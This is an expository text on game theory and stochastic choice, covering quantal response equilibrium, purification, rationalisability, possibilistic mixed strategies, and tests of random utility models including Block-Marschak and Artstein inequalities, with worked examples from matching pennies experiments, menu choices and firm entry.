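In the symmetric version, behaviour was very close to equilibrium. In the other two versions, the Column players moved in the direction that equilibrium predicts, and by roughly the predicted amount. The Row players went for the large prize and avoided the small one, as most people would expect, but equilibrium predicts that they would do neither.

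In all three equilibria, the list of best replies is {top, bottom} for Row and {left, right} for Column, so nobody chose anything outside it, and only the predicted proportions were wrong.

Most people also chose the option with the higher average payoff against the opponents they faced. In the 320 version, top would have earned a Row player 84.8 on average against the observed Column players, and bottom 73.6. Right would have earned a Column player 78.4 on average, and left 41.6. But it would not be an equilibrium for everyone to choose top and right either, because if every Column player chose right, Row players would do better with bottom.

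### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. It applies the idea of a random utility model to games. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, set it out as follows. Let $\pi$ be a list of probabilities, one for each action of each player, and let $\bar u_{ij}(\pi)$ be what player $i$ expects to earn from action $j$ if the others follow those probabilities. Each action also receives a random shock with a mean of zero, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the probability that action $j$ then has the highest total. Then $\pi$ is a QRE if

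$$\pi_{ij}=\sigma_{ij}(\bar u_i(\pi))\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } j$$

If players expect these probabilities from each other and respond with noise, their responses produce the same probabilities. Haile and colleagues mention several interpretations of the shocks. They may be errors in working out expected payoffs, or things players care about that the model omits. A modeller may also treat them only as a way to make responses change smoothly.

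Most applications use extreme-value shocks, which give the logit rule. In the 320 version, with a precision of $\beta$, the conditions are

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(320q-40)}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(40-80p)}}$$

Unlike in the Nash equilibrium, Row's own payoffs now affect how she plays. Suppose she played top exactly half the time. Column would be indifferent and would play left half the time too. Top would then earn Row 180 on average and bottom only 60, so she would play top more than half the time. Column would then play left less often, making top less attractive. But he can't go as low as one time in eight, because Row would then be indifferent and play top half the time, which would lead him to play left half the time again.

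This argument assumes only that each player chooses the better of two options more than half the time, and each of two equally good options half the time. It implies that Row plays top more than half the time and Column plays left between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. In the 44 version, it implies that Row plays top less than half the time and Column plays left between 50 and 91 per cent of the time. All four observed frequencies are within these ranges.

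The logit version predicts the sizes less well. With a precision of 0.05, it predicts 82 per cent top and 22 per cent left in the 320 version, where Goeree and Holt observed 96 and 16. In the 44 version it predicts 36 per cent top and 64 per cent left, against 8 and 80 observed. If both players have the same precision, the predicted share of top in the 320 version never exceeds about 85 per cent. Giving Row and Column separate precisions would fit both frequencies exactly, but fitting two observations with two adjustable numbers would be little evidence for the model.

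QRE also assumes that players correctly anticipate how often their opponents take each action, which is a strong assumption for a game they play only once. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, compare QRE with the cognitive hierarchy model, which drops accurate beliefs instead of exact best replies. In that model, some players choose at random, and each of the others chooses a best reply, believing that everyone else has thought fewer steps ahead.

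The cognitive hierarchy model can explain the same shifts. In the 320 version, a Row player who expects Column to choose at random takes top. A Column player who expects some opponents to reason that way, and the rest to choose at random, takes right. In the 44 version, the same two steps lead to bottom and left. Goeree and Holt's results are therefore good evidence against the Nash proportions but can't show whether noisy choices or mistaken beliefs caused the shifts. Rogers and colleagues ran experiments designed to separate the two and found signs of both, though the models fitted about equally well in most of their games.

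### Purification

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how a mixed equilibrium could arise even if almost nobody is indifferent. Suppose Row gets a small bonus $r$ for playing top, and Column a small bonus $c$ for playing left. Each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between $-k$ and $k$, and a negative bonus is a penalty. Both players know this range, but each knows only their own bonus.

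In the 320 version, Row now plays top if $40+280q+r$ is more than $80-40q$, and Column plays left if $80-40p+c$ is more than $40+40p$. The rules are therefore

$$\text{top if } r>40-320q,\qquad \text{left if } c>80p-40$$

Suppose that $k=40$, Row plays top 80 per cent of the time and Column plays left 20 per cent of the time. Row's cut-off is then $40-64=-24$, and her bonus exceeds it 80 per cent of the time. Column's cut-off is $64-40=24$, and his bonus exceeds it 20 per cent of the time. These frequencies match the ones we supposed, so this is an equilibrium. Smaller bonuses bring the frequencies close to those of the mixed equilibrium.

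| Largest bonus, $k$ | Row plays top | Column plays left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 50.9% | 12.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 50% | 12.5% |

Row has only one best reply unless her bonus is exactly at the cut-off. She doesn't randomize or try to keep Column indifferent. Column sees a mixture because he doesn't know her bonus. All three kinds of model can therefore describe Row correctly. Someone who knows her bonus can name her choice, while Column can only assign probabilities to top and bottom. An analyst who knows neither her bonus nor how likely each bonus is can only list {top, bottom}.

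A biased bonus affects Row's choices less in a game than when she chooses alone, because her opponent reacts. Suppose her bonus for top ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 while Column's still ranges from −1 to 1. If she were choosing alone between two otherwise tied options, she would take top 75 per cent of the time. In the game she takes it only 50.9 per cent of the time, because Column plays left 12.3 per cent of the time instead of 12.5, which is enough to offset the bias. The canteen diner had no opponent to react, so a vanishingly small bias could produce any split between two equally good dishes.

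Purification and QRE have the same structure. According to Haile and colleagues, a QRE is an equilibrium among fully rational players with private information if each player's shocks are independent of the others' and known only to that player, and if everyone knows the basic payoffs and the distribution of the shocks. The main difference is that Harsanyi's shocks shrink towards zero, while researchers who use QRE choose the shock size that best fits the data. With small shocks, purification predicts that Row plays top about half the time, so it does not explain why 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's Row players chose top.

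Purification also does not explain how players come to have the right beliefs, which is harder when the bonuses are small. With $k=0.1$, Row plays top 50.1 per cent of the time and Column plays left 12.5 per cent of the time. If Column believed that Row played top 51 per cent of the time, he would never play left. Purification therefore convincingly answers the objection that an indifferent player has no reason to mix in the right proportions, but it gives a much weaker reason to expect those proportions in a game that people play once.

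### Rationalisability

An analyst who doubts that players have accurate beliefs can make the weaker assumption that their beliefs are reasonable. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed that an option is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some reasonable belief about what the other player will choose. A belief is reasonable if it gives weight only to options that are best replies to some belief the other player could hold, where that belief must meet the same condition, and so on without end. The result is a list of options for each player, with no probabilities attached.

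In matching pennies, every option is on the list. Row can justify top if she expects left, Column can justify left if he expects bottom, Row can justify bottom if she expects right, and Column can justify right if he expects top, after which the chain repeats. All four outcomes are therefore possible, so in Selten's terms the area of the prediction is the whole set of outcomes, and no play of the game could refute it.

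The prediction is also the same in all three of Goeree and Holt's versions. Whether Row earns 44, 80 or 320 at top-left, her best reply is still top to left and bottom to right. The share of Row players choosing top rose from 8 per cent when the payoff was 44 to 96 per cent when it was 320, but rationalisability gives no reason to expect any change.

In other games it can be very precise. Haile and colleagues discuss a game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. The table shows Row's payoffs.

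| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A3 earns Row more than A2 whatever Column does, so no belief justifies A2. Likewise, B3 is better for Column than B1 whatever Row does. Once Row rules out B1 and Column rules out A2, A3 is better for Row than A1 against both B2 and B3, and B3 is better for Column than B2 against both A1 and A3. Only A3 and B3 are left, so a single play of anything else would refute the prediction. This pair is also the game's only Nash equilibrium.

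That precision depends on Row being confident that Column won't make a mistake. A1 gives her 15 if he plays B1, so A1 is her best reply if she puts a probability of more than one in eight on B1 and the rest on B3. In a logit QRE, by contrast, players take every action with some probability and allow for each other's mistakes.

### Possibility in place of probability

Hosni and Marchioni consider players who mix their options using possibility theory's degrees, from 0 to 1, instead of probabilities. In a possibilistic mixed strategy, at least one option must have a degree of 1, but the degrees need not add up to 1, so top and bottom can both be fully possible. In their model, an outcome's degree is the lower of the degrees of the two choices that lead to it, and a group of outcomes has the highest degree of any outcome in it.

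Players also need a way to evaluate such a strategy. One of the two methods that Hosni and Marchioni study, the Choquet integral, takes each step up in payoff, multiplies it by the degree of possibility of earning at least that much, and adds the results. If $\Pi$ stands for the degree of possibility, Row's expected payoff in the 320 version is

$$40+40\,\Pi(\text{Row wins})+240\,\Pi(\text{top-left})$$

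In an equilibrium, neither player can raise this number by changing their own degrees. Raising a degree never lowers a player's own expected payoff, because it can only make good outcomes more possible. Hosni and Marchioni therefore find that every game has an equilibrium in which everything is fully possible. In symmetric matching pennies, each player's Choquet value in this equilibrium is 80, the highest payoff either could get. They can't both get 80, because their actual payoffs always add up to 120.

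Corsi, Hosni and Marchioni (2024), in *Some notes on possibilistic randomisation with t-norm based joint distributions*, also consider other ways of combining the two players' degrees, such as multiplying them. They find that symmetric matching pennies has the same equilibria under every continuous rule of this kind. In each equilibrium, at most one of the four degrees is below 1. For example, Row might give top a degree of 0.4 if bottom, left and right are all fully possible.

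These degrees of possibility do not determine how often Row plays each move. When top and bottom both have a degree of 1, Row may play top always, never or half the time. Corsi and colleagues point out that a degree of possibility can serve as an upper limit on a probability. On that reading, a degree of 0.4 for top means that Row plays it at most 40 per cent of the time, which rules out the ordinary mixed equilibrium, where Row plays top half the time.

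The equilibria also don't always list best replies in the ordinary sense. The degree for top can be as low as 0, which means Row certainly plays bottom. Right is then a sure loss for Column, yet it can still be fully possible in equilibrium, because keeping it possible doesn't lower his expected payoff. That payoff depends only on the best outcome he could get.

Under Hosni and Marchioni's conditions, top must be fully possible in every equilibrium of Goeree and Holt's 320 version, because otherwise one of the players could gain by raising a degree of possibility. In the 44 version, bottom must be fully possible instead. Row's own payoffs therefore change the prediction, in the same direction that people's behaviour shifted. But a prize of 81 at top-left would have the same effect as one of 320, and top could be fully possible even if Row never played it.

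In the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria allow more choices than rationalisability does. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so staying silent is never a best reply and confessing is the only rationalisable choice. Corsi and colleagues find that confessing must be fully possible (degree 1) in every equilibrium, but staying silent can have any degree of possibility, including 1.

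An equilibrium is so easy to guarantee only because adding possibilities never hurts the player who adds them. *Games in possibility capacities with payoff expressed by fuzzy integral* (2019) considers players who want to minimize their expected payoff, as they would if it were a loss. Making more options possible can then hurt a player, and the paper gives an example, again using the Choquet integral, of a game with no equilibrium.

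It is also unclear what someone who plays a possibilistic mixed strategy does. A player with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 can choose by drawing from a bag of ten balls, but no similar device is available for possibility degrees of 0.4 and 1. *Equilibrium under uncertainty with Sugeno payoff* (2015) quotes Kozhan and Zarichnyi's remark that games in mixed strategies of this general kind have "no direct interpretation". Hosni and Marchioni accept that they are mainly exploring the mathematics, and offer an interpretation for only one kind of game.

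In the weak-link game, two players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earns 6 plus the lower of the two levels, minus the gap between their own level and the lower one. Any pair of equal levels is a Nash equilibrium, but each player earns 13 if both choose level 7 and only 7 if both choose level 1. Hosni and Marchioni treat a degree of possibility as a player's commitment to a level. Under their Choquet equilibrium, players may differ in their commitment to a low level only if they have the same commitment to a higher one. In one of their examples, the first player has a commitment of 0 to levels 1 and 2 and the second has a commitment of 1 to each, but both players have a commitment of 1 to level 5 and 0.5 to level 7.

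They see this as a reason for players to aim for the higher payoffs. That may be reasonable advice, but it is hard to test as a prediction, because commitments of 1 to level 5 and 0.5 to level 7 do not determine how often either player will choose either level.

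## Can a model that gives every option some probability be proved wrong?

No finite record of choices can contradict a model that gives every option some probability. Under the logit rule with a precision of 1, the canteen diner takes c on about 6 per cent of days. She could still take it twenty days running, with a probability of about 1 in a trillion trillion.

A single lunch of c refutes the list {a, b}, which excludes c. Twenty lunches of c would give an analyst very good reason to reject the logit rule, but they would not refute it, because the rule gives every option some probability. She has to decide how improbable a record must be before she rejects the rule, and many researchers set the threshold at 5 per cent.

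By that standard, the diner's split of 14 lunches of a to 5 of b is not quite enough to reject the rule. If a and b are equally likely, the probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction is about 0.064 (the two-sided p-value).

| Lunches of a | Lunches of b | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 24 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 28 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 140 | 50 | about 5 in 100 billion |

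If she splits the next 19 lunches 10 to 9, the total is 24 to 14 and the evidence against the rule looks weaker, but if she repeats the 14 to 5 split, most analysts would reject the rule.

The p-value can be small even when the rule is nearly right. If she ate 5,100 lunches of a and 4,900 of b, the p-value would be about 0.047, although an even split would describe her behaviour very well. If she tends to stay with a dish for several days, her lunches are not independent draws, and the p-value makes an uneven split look more surprising than it is.

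Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, count it as an advantage that a model with only positive probabilities is "logically consistent with all possible data sets". If a model gave an option zero probability, one accidental choice of that option could refute it, even if it predicted everything else well.

### Choosing the shocks to fit the behaviour

An analyst can test the even split because the logit rule specifies the distribution of the shocks to utility. If she can choose that distribution after seeing the data, she can protect the model from statistical rejection as well as refutation.

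In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players respond to expected payoffs plus random shocks. Haile and colleagues prove that for any finite game and any behaviour that gives every action some probability, some distribution of shocks makes that behaviour a QRE. This holds even if every shock must average zero and the shocks to a player's different actions must be independent. It also holds if the shocks must all have the same distribution but may depend on each other. Of these restrictions, only requiring both independence and a common distribution rules out any behaviour.

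A numerical example illustrates the construction for shocks with a common distribution. Suppose a player's payoff from action 1 is 10 lower than from action 2, and each shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −60 and 60. Suppose also that this interval is bent into a circle, so that 60 meets −60, and that shock 1 always lies 12 units further round than shock 2.

If shock 2 is between −60 and 48, shock 1 is 12 higher. That more than makes up for the 10 units of lost pay, so the player takes action 1. This happens with probability 108/120, or 90 per cent. If shock 2 is above 48, adding 12 would take shock 1 past 60, so it wraps around to the bottom of the interval and is 108 lower than shock 2. The player then takes action 2.

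She therefore takes the worse action 90 per cent of the time, although the shocks favour neither action on average:

$$0.9\times 12-0.1\times 108=0$$

If the interval runs from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, she takes action 1 with probability $1-12/(2\kappa)$, which is 50 per cent when $\kappa = 12$ and 99 per cent when $\kappa = 600$. Independent shocks can have the same effect if their distributions differ. For example, shock 2 could always be zero, while shock 1 is 20 nine times in ten and −180 otherwise.

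The construction extends to any number of players, because a player's expected payoff from each option depends only on what the others do. An analyst can take everyone's observed behaviour as given and tailor the shocks to each player separately. In Goeree and Holt's 320 version of matching pennies, 96 per cent of Row players chose top. QRE with tailored shocks fits that figure perfectly, but it would have fitted 4 per cent equally well.

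The theorem also applies to a single person choosing from one menu. With suitable shocks, a diner whose utilities for a, b and c are 10, 10 and 8 would eat c nine days in ten. An analyst who sees only her choices from one menu therefore can't infer anything about her utilities without assuming something about the shocks.

Haile and colleagues don't mean this as a criticism of QRE itself. In every application they knew of, researchers assumed independent shocks with a common distribution, usually the extreme-value one. How much these assumptions exclude depends on the game. In the three-by-three game where only A3 and B3 were rationalisable, logit equilibria can give A2 almost no probability and divide the rest between A1 and A3 in nearly any way that leaves A3 at least as likely as A1. A good fit in that game would be poor evidence for extreme-value shocks, since much weaker assumptions also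 make A3 at least as likely as A1.

### Restricting the shocks

One such assumption is that the shocks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The shocks on the circle are not exchangeable, because shock 1 is higher than shock 2 90 per cent of the time, even though each has the same distribution on its own. If two shocks are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be higher, so an action whose payoff is 10 lower can't be chosen more than half the time. More generally, a player with exchangeable shocks takes better actions more often than worse ones, and equally good actions equally often.

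The diner's 14-to-5 split is therefore evidence against every model with exchangeable shocks and equal utilities for a and b, not just the logit rule.

The same property restricts behaviour in a single game. In the 320 version of matching pennies, it alone implies the ranges given earlier for how often Row plays top and Column plays left, which together cover only 3/16 of all possible pairs of frequencies. Goeree and colleagues point out that in the symmetric version only one pair is possible, with both players choosing each option half the time.

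Exchangeability is a poor assumption when some options resemble each other more than others. A shared shock to the red and blue buses kept the second bus from taking passengers away from the car, but the three shocks are then not exchangeable, because the buses' shocks are correlated with each other and not with the car's. If the shocks must be exchangeable, each of the three equally good options again gets a third of the commuter's trips.

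It also fails when some options vary more in appeal than others. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, each with an independent normal shock added to its value. The shock has a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option is then chosen about a quarter of the time, while the middle one is almost never chosen. Similarly, someone might order an unfamiliar dish more often than a slightly better one that she always finds second best.

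A different restriction, invariance, allows such asymmetries but requires the distribution of shocks to stay the same when payoffs change. It yields predictions about how behaviour differs between games. Suppose a player's expected payoffs, given what the opponents actually do, change as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Action | Payoff, game 1 | Payoff, game 2 | Change relative to the average | Share, game 1 | Share, game 2 |
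|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | +3 | 30% | 35% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | −3 | 30% | 40% |

The actions are listed from largest gain to smallest. Haile and colleagues prove that the share of the first action, the combined share of the first two, and so on down the list can never fall. They call these shares rank-cumulative probabilities. Any shocks that made action 1 or 2 the best choice in game 1 still make one of them best in game 2, because both gained on action 3. But their combined share fell from 70 to 60 per cent, which no invariant shocks can explain. Action 1's share rose, so checking it alone would have missed the problem.

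In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) base a statistical test on a family of related inequalities. In the simplest case, we multiply each action's change in payoff by its change in probability and add the products. The sum must not be negative, but here it is $6(0.05)+3(-0.15)+0(0.10)=-0.15$.

With only two actions, the prediction is that a player takes an action at least as often when its advantage over the other action grows. Goeree and Holt's results fit this prediction. The table gives each advantage against the opponents that people actually faced.

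| Row's payoff at top-left | Advantage of top | Row chose top | Advantage of left | Column chose left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −4.8 | 8% | 33.6 | 80% |
| 80 | −1.6 | 48% | 1.6 | 48% |
| 320 | 11.2 | 96% | −36.8 | 16% |

The Column results require only that Column's shocks be unaffected by a change in Row's payoffs, since Column's own payoffs never changed. The Row results need a stronger assumption, that raising a prize from 44 to 320 leaves the size of the shocks alone, which is doubtful. Goeree and colleagues remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. Haile and colleagues also cite a test on auction data that rejected a fixed distribution, and a comparison of several games in which a single distribution predicted behaviour poorly.

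Goeree and colleagues propose to leave the shocks out and restrict a player's responses directly. In a regular QRE, the probabilities with which a player takes each action meet four conditions:

1. Every action has a positive probability.
2. The probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
3. Raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, makes that action more likely.
4. An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

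In matching pennies, these conditions imply that raising Row's payoff at top-left makes Row play top more often and Column play left less often. People's choices changed in both of these ways.

Regular QRE also allows responses that no additive shocks could produce. Under one such rule, an action's probability is proportional to its payoff, so a player choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1 takes the larger two thirds of the time, and does the same when the payoffs are 200 and 100. Under the logit rule with a fixed precision of 1, she would almost certainly take the 200. Goeree and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices did not become less variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred.

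This freedom is useful, but condition 4 still implies that equally good actions are equally likely, so regular QRE has the same difficulty with similar options as exchangeable shocks do. The prediction about changing payoffs also assumes that people follow the same response rule in every version of the game, which is close to assuming invariance.

### Changing the menu

An analyst can avoid most of these assumptions by changing which options are available while keeping the options the same. She assumes only that the distribution of utilities does not depend on the menu and that exact ties have zero probability. Utilities can otherwise vary in any way, including with shared shocks and unequal variances.

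In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found a set of conditions that all such random utility models meet. In the compact form given by *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), for every menu $A$ and every option $x$ in it,

$$\sum_{B\supseteq A}(-1)^{|B\setminus A|}P(x,B)\ge 0$$

The sum runs over all menus $B$ that contain $A$. It adds the probability of choosing $x$ from $B$ when $B$ has an even number of options that aren't in $A$, and subtracts it when that number is odd. Under random utility, the sum is the probability that $x$ ranks above everything else in $A$ and below everything outside $A$, so it can't be negative.

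Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the conditions are also sufficient. If choice probabilities for every menu satisfy them all, some random utility model produces exactly those probabilities. *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) uses this theorem to test random utility without assuming any particular distribution of shocks.

With three dishes, the conditions for a that could fail are

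$$P(a,\{a,b\})\ge P(a,\{a,b,c\}),\qquad P(a,\{a,c\})\ge P(a,\{a,b,c\})$$

$$1+P(a,\{a,b,c\})\ge P(a,\{a,b\})+P(a,\{a,c\})$$

Suppose the diner chooses a 50 per cent of the time from {a, b}, but 60 per cent of the time when c is also available. For the menu {a, b}, the sum is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$. In a random utility model, this sum is the probability that a beats b and loses to c, which can't be negative, so no such model fits. Whenever a is the best of the three dishes, it is also better than b, so it can't be the best of the three more often than it beats b.

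This example violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes another option more likely. With four or more options, choices can satisfy regularity and still violate random utility. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022) gives an example with three products and the default of buying nothing. People buy 20 per cent of the time when one product is available and 40 per cent of the time when any two are. Under random utility, this means nobody prefers two of the products to the default at once, since 20 and 20 make 40. People should therefore buy 60 per cent of the time when all three are available.

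If they buy only 50 per cent of the time, the default's share has still fallen at every step, from 80 to 60 to 50 per cent. But the Block-Marschak sum for the default is

$$1-3(0.8)+3(0.6)-0.5=-0.1$$

These tests depend on ruling out ties. A diner who finds dishes a and b equally good can choose dish a 50 per cent of the time from one menu and 60 per cent of the time from another, while always choosing one of her best dishes. If all options always tied, any choice probabilities would fit, just as universal indifference fits any record of single choices. The jump from 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore incompatible with random utility without ties, but compatible with the set-valued optimiser.

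The jump from 0.5 to 0.6 contradicts random utility only if those are the true probabilities, and an analyst sees only how often each option was chosen. Suppose the diner takes a on 50 of 100 days from the small menu and on 60 of 100 days from the large one. If her true probability of taking a were 55 per cent on both menus, a rise at least that big would happen about 9 per cent of the time. With 1,000 days on each menu and the same shares, it would happen less than once in 200,000 times. True probabilities that violate the conditions in Falmagne's theorem would refute random utility, but a record of choices can only give an analyst statistical grounds for rejecting it.

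Haile and colleagues extend the method to some games. Removing one of a player's actions usually changes how the opponents behave, and so changes the expected payoffs of the remaining actions. Haile and colleagues avoid this problem by studying games in which a leader moves first. Removing one of the leader's actions doesn't change the follower's reply to the others, so the leader's choices must satisfy the Block-Marschak conditions. If the leader has three actions, observing the full game and all three two-action versions gives nine testable restrictions.

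### Decoys, defaults and other tests

Adding an option that nobody wants can make people more likely to choose another one. In 1982 Joel Huber and colleagues described this as the asymmetric dominance effect, better known as the decoy effect. Suppose c is the same dish as a at the same price but in a smaller portion, so it is clearly worse than a but not clearly worse than b. The effect occurs if adding c raises the probability that people choose a, as in the jump from 0.5 to 0.6. McCausland and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which Rieskamp and colleagues found extensive evidence of the effect and called it "highly robust". Any explanation has to let the menu affect how people value or compare the options.

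A well-known supermarket experiment found a violation of the same form without a decoy. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a table with six jams on some days and added 18 more on others. Of all customers, 12 per cent bought a jam on the days with six but only 2 per cent on the days with 24, so the share buying none rose from 88 to 98 per cent when the menu grew. Dean and colleagues note that some attempts to repeat such experiments have failed, and that one review put the average effect of larger menus at zero.

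They argue that the usual test is too lenient because a model fails it only if adding options raises the share of people who choose the default. Suppose each jam has the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper. If 12 per cent of shoppers buy when offered six jams, about 40 per cent should buy when offered 24. If only 20 per cent did, the model would still pass the usual test because the share buying nothing had not risen, even though stable tastes imply about twice as many buyers.

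In one experiment, 1,833 people each made ten choices between a sure $3.50 and other sums of money written out as additions in words. There were 12 such sums, and each menu offered one, two or all of them. On average, people kept the $3.50 less often when all 12 were available than on the smaller menus, so a conventional comparison would probably have found no conflict with random utility. The data still rejected random utility, even without the choices from the largest menu. People kept the $3.50 more often on menus with two sums than random utility could explain, given their choices on menus with one. A plausible reason is that addition takes effort, which a utility for the money alone leaves out.

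McCausland and colleagues tested individuals instead. Each of 141 people chose six times from each of the 26 menus that five lotteries can form. They calculated how many times more probable each person's choices were under random utility than under a model with no restrictions on the probabilities. They found strong evidence against random utility for four people. The choices of 115 people were more probable under random utility, but for 93 of those people they were less than three times as probable.

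That factor could not have exceeded about 17, because the unrestricted model gave the Block-Marschak conditions a probability of about 6 per cent before seeing any choices, and the data could raise that to at most 100 per cent. Evidence against random utility has no such upper limit. Six choices per menu are also too few to show much about any one person, but the results taken together are good evidence that most of these people, though not all, chose consistently with random utility.

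In *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) tested a wider range of options, from pizza toppings to flight itineraries. Each of 1,042 Canadians chose from one menu in each of 32 categories, and about 40 people saw each menu. Some categories were designed to produce decoy effects. In most categories, the evidence slightly favoured regularity and random utility or was close to neutral. But a population's choice shares can hide violations by individuals. The shares must satisfy random utility if everyone does, and they can satisfy it even when some people don't.

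Testing is harder when some menus are missing, as they are in most datasets. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) shows that non-negative Block-Marschak sums then no longer guarantee that a random utility model fits. Every such model amounts to a mixture of strict rankings, so researchers can instead look for the mixture that comes closest to the observed shares and check whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. With 25 options there are about $1.6\times10^{25}$ rankings, so they can't try them all.

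Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, cut the time for one test of random utility from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. They applied it to pilot data from Dean and colleagues with 24 options and a default. They could not reject random utility, with p-values of 0.108 using only the default's shares and 0.139 using every option's. When they left out the largest menu and repeated the test on random subsets of 12 options and the default, the median p-value was about 0.42, compared with 0.14 for all 25. Testing a larger set of options can therefore reveal inconsistencies that do not show up in smaller sets.

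Chang and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, choose an Apple Watch from each of 8,807 menus 2,000 times. In the test of random utility, both models' p-values were zero to three decimal places. With more than 17 million choices from each model, even slight departures from random utility could lead to rejection, so the size of the departure is more informative than the p-value. By the researchers' measure, GPT-6 Luna was nearly twice as far from the closest random utility model as DeepSeek V4 Flash was.

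## How far does the list alone limit how often each option is chosen?

The list {a, b} doesn't limit how often one diner takes a. But if some of a canteen's diners have only one best dish, the diners' lists together limit the share of lunches that can be a.

Suppose that a and b are the only dishes and that everyone takes one of her best dishes. Half the diners like a best, 20 per cent like b best, and 30 per cent find the two equally good. The diners who like a best always take it, so its share is at least 50 per cent. The diners who like b best never take a, so its share is at most 80 per cent. If a fraction $t$ of the tied diners take a, its share is

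$$0.5+0.3t$$

Since $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1, every share from 50 to 80 per cent is possible. This holds however the tied diners choose, whether by tossing coins, following the order on the board or copying whoever is ahead of them in the queue.

A share of 85 per cent for a would refute the model, because at least 5 per cent of diners must have taken a when b was their only best dish. A small sample would give only statistical grounds for rejecting the model.

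### Artstein's inequalities

The same reasoning works for any number of options. Let $C$ be the list of a randomly drawn diner and $K$ any group of dishes. If her whole list lies inside $K$, she must choose from $K$, so

$$\Pr(\text{choice in }K)\ge\Pr(C\subseteq K)$$

Applying this to all the dishes outside $K$ gives an upper limit. A diner can choose from $K$ only if at least one dish on her list is in $K$:

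$$\Pr(\text{choice in }K)\le\Pr(C\cap K\ne\varnothing)$$

These are Artstein's inequalities, after Zvi Artstein, who published the underlying theorem in 1983. They must hold for every group of dishes, and checking each dish separately can miss a violation. Suppose half the diners have the list {a, b} and the other half {c, d}. Shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent for a, b, c and d are impossible, because a and b together would have 80 per cent of the lunches although only half the diners list either of them. Separate checks would miss this, because each dish alone could have any share from 0 to 50 per cent.

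Artstein's theorem also implies the converse. If the shares satisfy the inequality for every group, some way of breaking ties produces exactly those shares. For a finite number of diners, this follows from Hall's marriage theorem. Suppose the cook prepares one plate for each of 100 diners, in the observed proportions, and tries to give each diner a dish on her list. By Hall's theorem, he fails exactly when, for some group of dishes, there are more diners whose lists contain only dishes from that group than there are plates from it. The inequalities are therefore all that the lists imply about the shares, and any further restriction must come from an assumption about tie-breaking.

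Checking every inequality can be slow. *Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) notes that $r$ possible outcomes give $2^r-1$ inequalities, or more than a million for 20 outcomes, although many are usually redundant. For example, if nobody's list contains both a and d, the upper limit on how often a or d is chosen follows from the separate limits for a and d.

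### When either of two firms could enter

Economists seldom know what share of people has each list. They usually start with a model whose payoffs are partly unknown and work out which lists each possible set of payoffs would produce. They then keep every set of payoffs that is consistent with how often people chose each option in the data. This is called partial identification, because the data may narrow down the payoffs without determining them.

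Suppose two firms each decide whether to open a shop in a town. Before fixed costs, a firm earns 10 if it is alone and 4 if both open. Each firm's fixed cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, independently of the other's. The firms know both costs, but the analyst does not. A firm with a cost below 4 opens regardless of what its rival does, and a firm with a cost above 10 never opens. A firm with a cost between 4 and 10 opens only if its rival stays out.

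| | Firm 2's cost below 4 (20%) | Firm 2's cost 4 to 10 (30%) | Firm 2's cost above 10 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's cost below 4 (20%) | Both open | Firm 1 alone | Firm 1 alone |
| Firm 1's cost 4 to 10 (30%) | Firm 2 alone | Either firm alone | Firm 1 alone |
| Firm 1's cost above 10 (50%) | Firm 2 alone | Firm 2 alone | Neither opens |

In the middle cell, which covers 9 per cent of towns, there are two equilibria without randomising. Only firm 1 opens in one and only firm 2 opens in the other, and the model does not determine which occurs. Both firms open in 4 per cent of towns, and neither opens in 25 per cent. Firm 1 must be alone in $0.06+0.10+0.15=31$ per cent of towns and may also be alone in some or all of the middle 9 per cent, so its share is between 31 and 40 per cent. The same limits apply to firm 2.

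Now suppose the analyst does not know what the firms earn when both open, and calls these amounts $r_1$ and $r_2$. She observes both firms in 4 per cent of towns, neither in 25 per cent, and each firm alone in 35.5 per cent. Both open only if each firm's cost is below what it would earn, so $(r_1/20)(r_2/20)=0.04$, or $r_1r_2=16$. Recalculating the limits for firm 1 gives

$$0.21+\frac{r_1}{40}\le 0.355\le 0.5-\frac{r_2}{40}$$

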